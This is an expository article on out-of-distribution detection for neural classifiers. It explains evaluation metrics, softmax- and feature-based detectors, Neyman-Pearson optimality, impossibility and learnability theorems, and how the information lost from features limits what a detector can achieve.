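# Can a Classifier Detect Out-of-Distribution Inputs? Features, Logits, Density Estimation and Hypothesis Testing

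## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. For example, a classifier trained only to label photographs as cats or dogs will give one of those labels to a photograph of an aeroplane, sometimes with high confidence. An OOD detector is meant to flag the photograph before anyone acts on the label.

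Many detectors use the classifier's internal numbers. Researchers disagree about whether this can work, since a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may hold no information about what is neither. Benchmark results since 2016 suggest that it often holds enough. In *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should expect it to. Their example is an aeroplane, which looks nothing like either animal but may share whatever the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs. The main alternatives don't use the classifier, and instead either estimate the density of the training data or run a statistical test on the input.

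Much of the practical interest comes from safety engineering. Engineers approve an autonomous vehicle for a stated range of conditions, called its operational design domain, and their safety claims don't apply outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. The detector's ordinary output may not show that anything is wrong, so the vehicle needs a separate monitor.

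### What counts as out-of-distribution

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) gives a common formal statement of the problem. Let P be the distribution that produced the training images, and let Q be some other distribution, called the out-distribution. Anything drawn from P is in-distribution (ID). Each test image comes from P or Q, and the detector has to decide which from the image alone. Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore depends on where it came from. If P and Q can both produce the same image, no detector can tell which one did.

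In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count Q as out-of-distribution only if practically all of its probability lies where P has practically none. This definition fits a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier, but it fits less well when the sources overlap, as with scans from two hospitals that own similar machines.

The literature distinguishes two of the ways distributions can differ. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, like the aeroplane. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not their correct labels, so p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, where x is the input and y its label. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for an image of a dog is the same in both conditions.

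Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on its purpose. Users normally want a classifier to handle a dark or blurred photograph, and a detector that rejects the photograph prevents that. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore treat semantic shift as the usual target. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the model to decide only on inputs that closely resemble its training data. Zhang and colleagues go further and count covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID.

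Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far OOD, which hardly resemble it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. There is no agreed boundary between the two. In the earlier version of the suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far OOD data also differ plainly in style. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, uses distance in the model's feature space. For ImageNet-1K, a collection with a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear semantic boundary and sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so near OOD is harder by construction on that benchmark.

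Resemblance to the training data also doesn't always predict how hard an input is to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images of skin lesions and tested detectors on images with ink marks. One common detector scored 31.5% higher on red marks than on black ones, although red ink looks more like a lesion and would be expected to be harder to detect.

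OOD detection differs from the much older problem of finding outliers, observations that lie far from the rest. Suppose that one cat photograph in ten thousand shows a hairless cat, both in training and in later use. The photograph is an outlier, but it is also ID because the source has not changed, so an OOD detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. Conversely, a new source may produce inputs that lie where the training data are dense, and these are OOD without being outliers. As Yang and colleagues point out, outlier detection searches a complete dataset for members unlike the majority, whereas an OOD detector learns from one dataset and must then deal with inputs that arrive later.

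### From an input to a score

Successive layers of a neural classifier turn an image's pixels into a vector of numbers, and the vector in the next-to-last layer holds the image's features. ResNet-18, a small image network common in this research, has 512 features. The last layer combines the features into one raw number, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

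If the cat-and-dog classifier produces logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the softmax gives cat a probability of about 0.95 and dog about 0.05. Logits of 1 and −2 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The probabilities over the known classes always add up to one. If the input is an aeroplane, the classifier still divides all the probability between cat and dog, because it has no output for "neither".

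A post-hoc detector adds a score and a threshold to a trained classifier. The score is a single number for each input, and by the convention used here, higher scores go to inputs that seem more like ID data. The detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags the others as OOD. This leaves the network unchanged, which Yang and colleagues regard as a real advantage in production systems, where retraining can be prohibitively expensive.

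Post-hoc detectors fall into two main families. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Logit-based detectors use the logits, or the probabilities computed from them, and treat a low-confidence prediction as a sign that the input is OOD. Some methods combine the two. The last layer computes the logits from the features, so both families depend on the same feature vector.

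### AUROC and FPR@95

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores as more ID than a random OOD input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

Suppose a detector gives three ID inputs the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs the scores 0.7 and 0.4. The ID input has the higher score in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

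AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of ID inputs the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts as the threshold falls. In the example, the detector accepts two of the three ID inputs, then the first OOD input, then the last ID input, then the last OOD input. The area under the resulting curve is again 5/6.

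The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be useless as a probability and still work for detection. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence in its predictions was 91%, but its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so the AUROC was 0.90.

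An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the two groups the wrong way round, and the most likely cause is a flaw in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, recorded an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents. The supposedly unknown class turned out to be one that the model had trained on. After the model was retrained without that class, the same detector reached 0.911.

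A deployed detector needs a single threshold, and FPR@95 measures performance at the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at that threshold. (FPR stands for false positive rate, with ID as the positive class.) The small example has only three ID inputs, so the threshold has to drop to 0.6 to accept them all. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 0.7, so FPR@95 is one half.

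Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, define OOD as the positive class. The same name then means the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is one third in the example. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR@95. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, a simple detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 0.953 but still accepted 34.7% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold.

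Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the fraction of flagged inputs that are actually OOD does. Suppose 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the detector has an FPR@95 of 35%. It flags 65 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about one flagged input in nine is OOD. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs.

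What counts as ID matters at least as much as the choice of measure. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple detector had an AUROC of 0.76 against near OOD images. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID data, the AUROC fell to 0.61, with the classifier, detector and OOD images unchanged.

### The softmax baseline and its successors

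The simple detector in these tests is Hendrycks and Gimpel's, which scores an input by its largest softmax probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They used the score for two separate tasks, predicting the classifier's mistakes (which also occur on ID inputs) and detecting OOD inputs. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.95. It was much lower when the ID and OOD data were similar, at 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs.

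Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN in 2017. It divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and alters each image slightly to raise its top probability, a change that tends to affect ID images more. In the test where the baseline had accepted 34.7% of OOD images, ODIN accepted 4.3%. But they had tuned its settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a detector in real use would not have. Zhang and colleagues later tuned ODIN on images from separate classes and tested it on near OOD data for CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 0.83 and the baseline's was 0.88. The network and the test images had also changed, so the tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

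Dozens of other scores followed. Feature-based detectors began in 2018 with a method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. A later one uses the distance to the nearest training examples. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, including some that change the training, and found that none was best overall. The nearest-neighbour detector was the best post-hoc method on near OOD data for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.91, but on ImageNet-1K its AUROC was 0.71, below the 2016 baseline's 0.76.

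Li and colleagues attribute such results to what the detectors measure. They argue that feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, that logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and that neither quantity shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. They also argue that the resulting errors follow from training on ID classes alone, so a better score, a larger model or a better estimate of uncertainty will not remove them.

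They neither deny that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks nor claim that the task itself is hopeless. The extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), notes that a dog is plainly distinguishable from a car or a truck. Training a classifier only to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn that difference.

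## The best possible detector, and why none works against every unknown distribution

How well a detector can do depends on what its designer knows about the out-distribution Q. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, published in 1933, gives the best possible detector when the designer knows Q exactly. If the designer knows nothing about Q, every detector fails against some choice of it. Real detectors fall between these extremes, and their guarantees depend on what their designers assume.

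### The best detector for a known out-distribution

Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of P and Q at an input x, which are roughly how much probability each distribution places near x. A detector tests the null hypothesis that x is ID against the alternative that it came from Q. The detector's false-alarm rate, α, is the share of ID inputs it flags, and its power is the share of OOD inputs it flags. For example, an FPR@95 of 35% means a power of 65% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

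Neyman and Pearson (1933) worked out which test has the most power. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with a false-alarm rate of α or less has more power than the one that flags x whenever

q(x) / p(x) > k,

where the constant k makes the false-alarm rate equal to α. The quantity on the left is the likelihood ratio. (If many inputs have a ratio of exactly k, the test may need to flag some of them at random to reach α.)

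Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier's training images are 55% clear photographs of dogs, 36% clear photographs of cats, 5% blurred photographs and 4% night-time photographs, and that a detector can tell only these four kinds apart. Q is the distribution of images from a faulty camera, with 15% clear dogs, 15% clear cats, 68% blurred photographs and 2% night-time ones. The likelihood ratio is 68/5, or 13.6, for blurred photographs and at most 0.5 for the other kinds. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector flags the blurred photographs and catches 68% of the faulty camera's images. A detector that flags the night-time photographs, the rarest kind in training, catches only 2%.

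To prove this, let R be the set of inputs that the likelihood-ratio test flags, and let S be the set flagged by another test with no more false alarms. After removing the inputs that both tests flag, what is left of S has no more probability under P than what is left of R. Every input left in R has q(x) > k p(x), and every input left in S has q(x) ≤ k p(x), so what is left of S has no more probability under Q either. The other test therefore has no more power.

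Because the likelihood ratio is best at every false-alarm rate, it also gives the highest possible AUROC. Knowing P exactly is not enough to guarantee this. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) used images generated by a model as the ID data. The model could also compute densities, so they knew p(x) exactly. They used photographs of celebrities as the OOD data. Scoring images by their true density gave an AUROC of 0.96. A second model, only partly trained on the first model's images, gave 0.98, because its errors lowered the density of the celebrity photographs more than that of the ID images.

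Bayes' rule leads to the same ratio. If a share π of all test inputs comes from Q, then

Pr(OOD | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p(x), and writing r for the likelihood ratio, turns this into π r / (π r + 1 − π), which increases with r. Changing π therefore changes the probabilities but not the order of the inputs. For example, a blurred photograph has a 93% probability of being OOD if half of all inputs come from the faulty camera, but a 12% probability if only 1% do.

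*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that the probability of being ID and the inverted likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) are equivalent detectors under AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A designer with plenty of examples from both P and Q doesn't need to estimate densities, since an ideal two-class classifier trained to tell them apart computes the probability of being ID directly.

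Changing the coordinates of the inputs changes their density but not the likelihood ratio. Suppose x is the brightness of an image, from 0 to 1. P is uniform, so p(x) = 1, and Q gives more probability to bright images, with q(x) = 2x. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore 2x. If the software stores y = x² instead, both densities are divided by 2x, the rate at which y changes with x. The ID density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for an image of brightness 0.1 and 0.56 for one of brightness 0.9. The dark image now has nine times the density of the bright one, although the images are the same. The OOD density becomes 1, so the ratio is still 2x.

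The same cancellation happens under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, because both densities are multiplied by the same factor. The map from an image to a classifier's features is usually not invertible, so this argument doesn't apply to a detector that uses only the features.

### Every detector has a blind spot

Now suppose the designer knows nothing about Q. For any detector, let A be the set of inputs it accepts. If the detector flags a share α of ID inputs, with 0 < α < 1, then A has probability 1 − α under P. Let Q be P restricted to A. Sampling from Q means drawing inputs from P and discarding any that the detector flags. The density q(x) is p(x)/(1 − α) inside A and zero outside it.

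Q differs from P because P sometimes produces inputs outside A and Q never does. Yet the detector flags none of Q's inputs, so its power is zero, whereas flagging inputs at random would give a power of α. The argument holds for any detector, even one built with perfect knowledge of P.

For the detector that flags blurred photographs, this Q is the training source without its blurred photographs. Few users would want an alarm for inputs from this Q. Even a detector built for it would catch only 5.3% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95 for every input that Q produces.

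The argument is stronger if Q covers only a small part of A. Suppose Q produces only night-time photographs. The same detector still flags none of them, while a detector that flags night-time photographs catches them all and raises false alarms on only 4% of ID inputs. More generally, if P has a density and α is at most one half, A contains a region B with probability α under P. Let Q be P restricted to B. The original detector catches nothing from Q, while a detector that flags exactly B catches everything, with the same false-alarm rate. Building the second detector requires knowing which region Q occupies.

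AUROC has the same weakness. Let Q be P restricted to the 5% of ID inputs with the highest scores. If no two inputs have the same score, the detector's AUROC is 0.025.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a related theorem. Let φ be a test statistic, meaning any function that turns an input into a single number, even one that uses exact knowledge of P. Suppose that, when x is drawn from P, the conditional distribution of x given φ(x) is non-degenerate for a set of φ(x) values with positive probability. Then there are distributions Q, different from P, against which the test's power equals its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than guessing.

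The assumption requires that the score not uniquely identify the input that produced it. Practical image scores easily satisfy this, since a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and its score is a single number. The assumption fails if, for instance, each input is a single number and the score is that number, but the argument from the accepted set A still applies.

The proof of the theorem constructs Q from P by making some ID inputs more common and others with the same score less common. Q then differs from P, but the scores have the same distribution under both. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from each, and the AUROC is 0.5.

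They illustrate this with a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Its density depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so a detector that scores points by density can't detect a change that preserves those distances. One of their out-distributions moves every point onto a diagonal line at its original distance. The bell-shaped distribution places zero probability on that line, so a detector that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would catch every OOD point with no false alarms. The density detector has an AUROC of 0.5, even when it uses the exact density.

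### Assumptions that make detection possible

The most natural assumption is that P and Q don't overlap. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it can produce inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that every test has some probability of error if Q sometimes produces inputs in the support of P. If the supports are disjoint and the designer knows P exactly, detection is trivial because the detector can accept x when p(x) is above zero and flag it otherwise.

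In practice the designer has only a finite sample from P. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study what can be learned from such a sample, given a class of models and a family of possible pairs of P and Q. Detection is learnable for that family if, as the sample grows, the error of a single algorithm trained only on ID examples approaches the lowest error possible within the model class. The same rate of convergence must hold for every pair.

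OOD detection is not learnable for the family of all pairs of ID and OOD distributions, unless the model class is trivial, because the two distributions can overlap. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, a trained detector's overall error is (1 − π) times its error on ID inputs plus π times its error on OOD inputs, which is a straight line in π. But the best treatment of an input that both distributions can produce depends on π. Accepting it is better when OOD inputs are rare, and flagging it is better when they are common, so the lowest achievable error follows a bent line. The training sample carries no information about π, and no single detector can achieve the lowest error at every π.

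Disjoint supports remove this problem, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable for a model class that has finite VC dimension and meets two mild conditions. VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that the models can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. For fully connected neural networks and common logit-based scores computed from them, detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

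Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size. With a single known class, the model class must also contain almost every way of dividing the inputs into ID and OOD. The result is therefore of little practical help to an engineer with 50,000 photographs. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC and leaves open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

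*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), removes the limits on the model class and relaxes the goal by allowing the algorithm as many ID examples as it needs, even if that number can't be stated in advance. Disjoint supports are still not enough. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of P and Q, and these Qs can collectively cover almost any region that contains no sample point. To detect them all, the algorithm would have to flag nearly everything outside its sample, including most new ID inputs. If half of the test inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25% for every pair with disjoint supports.

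Further assumptions change the answer. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results, all of which also assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | What the detector accepts | Does it succeed with enough data? | Can the designer know how much data in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q are more than a known distance τ apart | Inputs within τ of a training example | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
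| The ID density is smooth, to a known degree | Regions where the estimated ID density is high enough | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The OOD density is smooth, to a known degree | Inputs very close to a training example | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The ID support is convex | The smallest convex region around the training examples | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
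| The ID support is convex and P has a density | The same convex region | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Because no input within τ of an ID example can come from Q, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an OOD input. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the ID region. But if that region is ten times as wide as τ, filling it takes on the order of 10^d examples in d dimensions. This is impractical for raw pixels, so distance-based detectors usually measure distance between features, and their designers have to assume that the gap exists in feature space.

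Smooth here means Hölder continuous, so between two points a distance d apart, the density changes by at most C times d^γ, for known constants C and γ. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero throughout the ID region, it can't jump to a large value just outside. Little of Q's probability then lies close to the training examples, so a detector can safely accept a small ball around each one. If the ID density is smooth instead, it must fall gradually to zero before Q's region begins, so few ID inputs lie near the border. These results don't require a fixed gap between the two regions, so they cover some near-OOD cases.

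A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains everything between the training examples, so a detector can safely accept that whole area. But suppose P spreads 99% of its probability over the edge of a disc. A polygon with its corners at the training examples touches the edge only at those corners, so it misses at least 99% of future ID inputs, however large the sample. Requiring P to have a density rules this case out, because the edge then has zero probability.

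An older line of theory restricts the possible shapes of the ID region more tightly. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see only examples from inside an unknown region but must also classify points outside it, a problem the paper links to OOD detection. The safest rule accepts only points that lie in every candidate region containing the sample. Researchers have long known that this rule works, with a sample size fixed in advance, exactly when the intersections of candidate regions have finite VC dimension. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition because the intersection of two boxes is another box. Half-spaces in two or more dimensions do not, because their intersections include polygons and polyhedra with any number of sides.

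Ben-David and colleagues settle the harder case in which the answer must be one of the candidate regions. The candidates must then have finite VC dimension. For any sample, there must also be a list of candidates that fit it, such that each point outside the safest region belongs to only a small share of the listed candidates. The list's length may depend on how small that share must be, but not on the sample.

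A designer can also make the problem easier by testing many inputs together. In *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) consider a batch of m test inputs that all come from P or all from Q. They use the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q. As m grows, the test's power approaches 1 if √m × W grows without limit. If √m × W shrinks to zero, the power is no higher than the false-alarm rate, and if it settles at a positive constant, the power stays between the false-alarm rate and 1.

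Caron and colleagues interpret the favourable condition as an absence of overlap, but a fixed difference between overlapping distributions also satisfies it. If two bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.5 apart, the best possible AUROC for a single input is about 0.64. The average of 100 inputs has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 is obvious. Averaging helps with monitoring a day's output from one camera, but not when a vehicle has to respond to one road sign. Caron and colleagues' image experiment scores single images, so the theorems about large batches don't explain why the Wasserstein score has an AUROC of 0.853 and the largest softmax probability has 0.799.

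### How much the worst case matters

The distributions in the impossibility proofs are artificial. No camera or hospital produces exactly the inputs that a particular detector accepts, so a designer can reasonably ignore such distributions. The definition used in OpenOOD v1.5 already excludes any Q that places much of its probability on inputs that P could also produce.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath themselves doubt that overlap matters for standard image benchmarks. They argue that nobody would expect the distribution behind CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles to produce a house number, even in an infinite sample, although no experiment can confirm this. They therefore blame estimation error when a generative model gives house numbers a higher density than its own training images. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks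 have favourable properties that the worst case lacks.

This is a good reason not to read the theorems as predictions of failure on any particular benchmark. But ordinary data can also fall into a detector's blind spot. The detector tested on images of skin lesions did much worse on black ink than on red ink, though the images weren't specially designed to defeat it. An attacker who can try inputs on a detector can also search for ones it accepts.

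A detector that adapts to deployment data still needs assumptions if nobody labels the data as ID or OOD. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their thresholds as such data arrive. Suppose the scores that used to make up the most suspicious 5% become more common. If the ID data have drifted, the detector should become more tolerant to keep its false-alarm rate at 5%. But if OOD inputs with exactly those scores have arrived, it should keep flagging them. The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases. When OOD inputs make up 10% of the data, a detector that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% under drift can catch at most 34% of them, while the original threshold would catch them all.

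A designer therefore has to decide which out-distributions matter, and choosing a score already does this implicitly. Take any bounded score s(x), with higher values for inputs that seem more ID, and define

q(x) = p(x) e^(−s(x)) / C,

where C makes the total probability 1. The likelihood ratio is then e^(−s(x)) / C, which falls as the score rises. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, s is the best possible detector for this Q. For the largest softmax probability, this Q is a version of the training source in which images with low-confidence predictions turn up more often.

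Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the density p(x) is the best score when Q is uniform. A uniform distribution over pixel values produces random noise, and they argue that we shouldn't expect learning to tell natural images from noise to help much with detecting natural images of other classes. Whether Q is uniform also depends on the coordinates, since a distribution that is uniform in brightness is not uniform in squared brightness.

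An assumption about Q can be useful without being exact, because only the order of the likelihood ratios matters. A designer who expected the faulty camera to produce 40% blurred photographs instead of 68% would still flag the blurred ones first. Detectors that use a classifier's features or logits also work only if inputs from Q have different features or logits from in-distribution inputs, even though the classifier only had to learn the differences between its known classes.

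## When a classifier's features lack the information needed

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs benefits from a feature that responds to ear shape, but not from one that distinguishes fur from metal, because every training image shows fur. It may therefore learn to respond to pointed shapes and ignore the material. An aeroplane with pointed wingtips could then have the same features as a cat with pointed ears, and any detector that uses only the features would give both images the same score.

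Li and colleagues' first argument against feature-based detectors is that training optimizes the features only for separating the known classes, so they may omit all other information about the input. It follows logically that no calculation on the features can recover what they omit. This also applies to logit-based and combined detectors, because the logits depend only on the features. The evidence on how much real networks omit is mixed.

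### How lost information limits a detector

Images from P and images from Q each have a distribution of features. The total variation T between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of feature vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Computing features can lower the total variation but never raise it, because every set of feature vectors corresponds to a set of images. Suppose the network's only feature is pointedness, and it classes half of the cats and dogs as pointed, because of their ears, along with 60% of the aeroplanes. The total variation is 1 for the images, because fur can always be distinguished from metal, but only 0.1 for the features.

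Now take any detector that uses only the features. At some threshold it accepts a share a of ID inputs and a share b of OOD inputs. The accepted inputs correspond to a set of feature vectors, so a can't exceed b by more than T. Taking the area under the curve of a against b gives

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(b + T, 1) db = 1/2 + T − T²/2.

With T = 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.595. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) applies the same derivation to telling generated images from real ones.

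The best detector often falls short of this limit. In the example with pointed shapes, the best possible AUROC is 0.55, counting ties as half. For the earlier pair of bell curves with means 0.5 apart, T is about 0.20, so the limit is 0.68, but the best AUROC was 0.64. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the formula as the AUROC of the best possible detector, which is true only for some pairs of distributions.

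FPR@95 has a similar limit. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept at least 95% − T of OOD inputs, so with T = 0.1 its FPR@95 is at least 85%. The same limit holds if OOD is the positive class.

These limits also imply that if a detector has an FPR@95 of 15%, T is at least 0.80, so the features must contain a good deal of information about the difference. A poor result proves much less, because the features may contain information that the score doesn't use.

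### Dogs, cats and the oracle probe

Li and colleagues illustrate the loss with a ResNet-18 that they trained on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs. Cats were the only animals it had trained on, so it could recognise them by any trait that distinguishes animals from vehicles, and dogs have those traits too. When they plotted the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. The Mahalanobis detector, a 2018 method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features, had an AUROC of 0.537.

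This fits the argument but doesn't show that the features had lost the information. The plot shows only two of the 512 directions, and the AUROC evaluates only one score. By the limit above, an AUROC of 0.537 implies only that T is at least 0.04.

T would be large even if dogs and cats had exactly the same features. If the three known classes are equally common, two thirds of ID inputs have aeroplane or truck features and no dogs do, so T is 2/3. Someone who knew that the OOD inputs were dogs could build a detector that treats everything catlike as suspicious, and it would reach an AUROC of 0.83. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it could flag only 15% of the cats, and therefore only 15% of the dogs. The Mahalanobis score doesn't single out catlike inputs in this way, because it measures the distance to the nearest class, whichever class that is.

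Training a second classifier on the features is a more direct way to find out what they contain. Li and colleagues used an oracle probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD features and tested on features it had not seen. They applied it to four networks trained on ImageNet-1K: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The OOD data came from Textures, the wildlife collection iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection whose classes are not among the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K.

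On the harder OOD sets, the probe could not clearly separate ID from OOD features. Li and colleagues call the remaining error, 1 minus the probe's AUROC, irreducible. Unlike an ordinary detector, the probe is trained on labelled OOD examples, so they treat its performance as the best any feature-based detector could achieve. The error falls only slowly with larger networks and broader pretraining. Even the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained without labels on internet-scale data, had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

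The linear probe's error may be higher than the lowest error possible with the same features, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for it. A linear probe can only add up the features with fixed weights. If the OOD features formed a cluster in the middle of a ring of ID features, its AUROC would be close to 0.5, while the distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. The Mahalanobis score is not linear, so the probe is not guaranteed to beat it. The probe also learns from a finite sample, and with hundreds or thousands of features it may fit chance patterns in that sample. Both problems raise the measured error, though chance variation in the test data can move it in either direction.

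Part of the error may also be unrelated to the network, since some photographs could have come from either collection. Whatever the true minimum error is, it applies only to one layer of one network. An earlier layer or a differently trained network may retain information that this layer lost.

On the other hand, the AUROC can understate how much information is missing. As with the dogs, a probe can score well by learning which known classes the OOD inputs resemble, even if it can't tell those inputs apart from members of the classes. The probe therefore gives useful evidence that features lack information on hard benchmarks, but it doesn't measure exactly how much.

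### Domain feature collapse

Li and colleagues argue only that features may lack the necessary information. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) try to prove that features must lack it when the training set covers a single domain, meaning that all the images share a context that has no bearing on their labels. For example, every image may be an X-ray. That fact would help a detector reject a photograph of a street, but it doesn't help a classifier tell one disease from another.

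The proof uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to record z. The mutual information I(x; z) is the number of bits that knowing x saves when recording z, and it is zero if x and z are independent.

Let x be an image, y its label and z its features. The features are sufficient for the label if I(x; y | z) = 0, meaning that once z is known, the image has nothing more to add about y. The image itself is sufficient, but it also contains a great deal that is irrelevant. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so that it contains only what the label requires. The theory of the information bottleneck describes training as a search for such a representation, using the loss

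L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

The first term penalises features for holding information about the image, and the second rewards them for holding information about the label. The constant β sets the balance.

In the theorem, an image consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other. Within the training data, x_y alone determines the label. Under these assumptions, any sufficient z with the lowest possible loss has I(x_d; z) = 0.

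The network computes z from x without randomness, so I(x; z) equals H(z). All sufficient representations contain the same amount of information about the label, so the second term of the loss is the same for all of them, and the best one has the lowest entropy. If cats and dogs are equally common, one bit is enough to encode the label. A representation that depends only on x_d can't predict the label, and one that depends on both parts uses extra bits to encode x_d without predicting the label any better. The representation that minimizes the loss must therefore depend on x_y alone.

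Taken literally, the result means that every cat in the example would have exactly the same features, because the one bit that remains is the class itself.

The theorem also doesn't determine how features behave on OOD inputs, because entropy and mutual information are averages over the training distribution. For example, two networks trained on animal photographs could treat them all identically, except that the second has an extra feature, which is zero for anything with fur and large for anything metallic. The bottleneck loss only removes irrelevant information that varies during training, and the extra feature is always zero then, so it adds no entropy and both networks have the same loss. But the second network's features would separate aeroplanes from animals perfectly.

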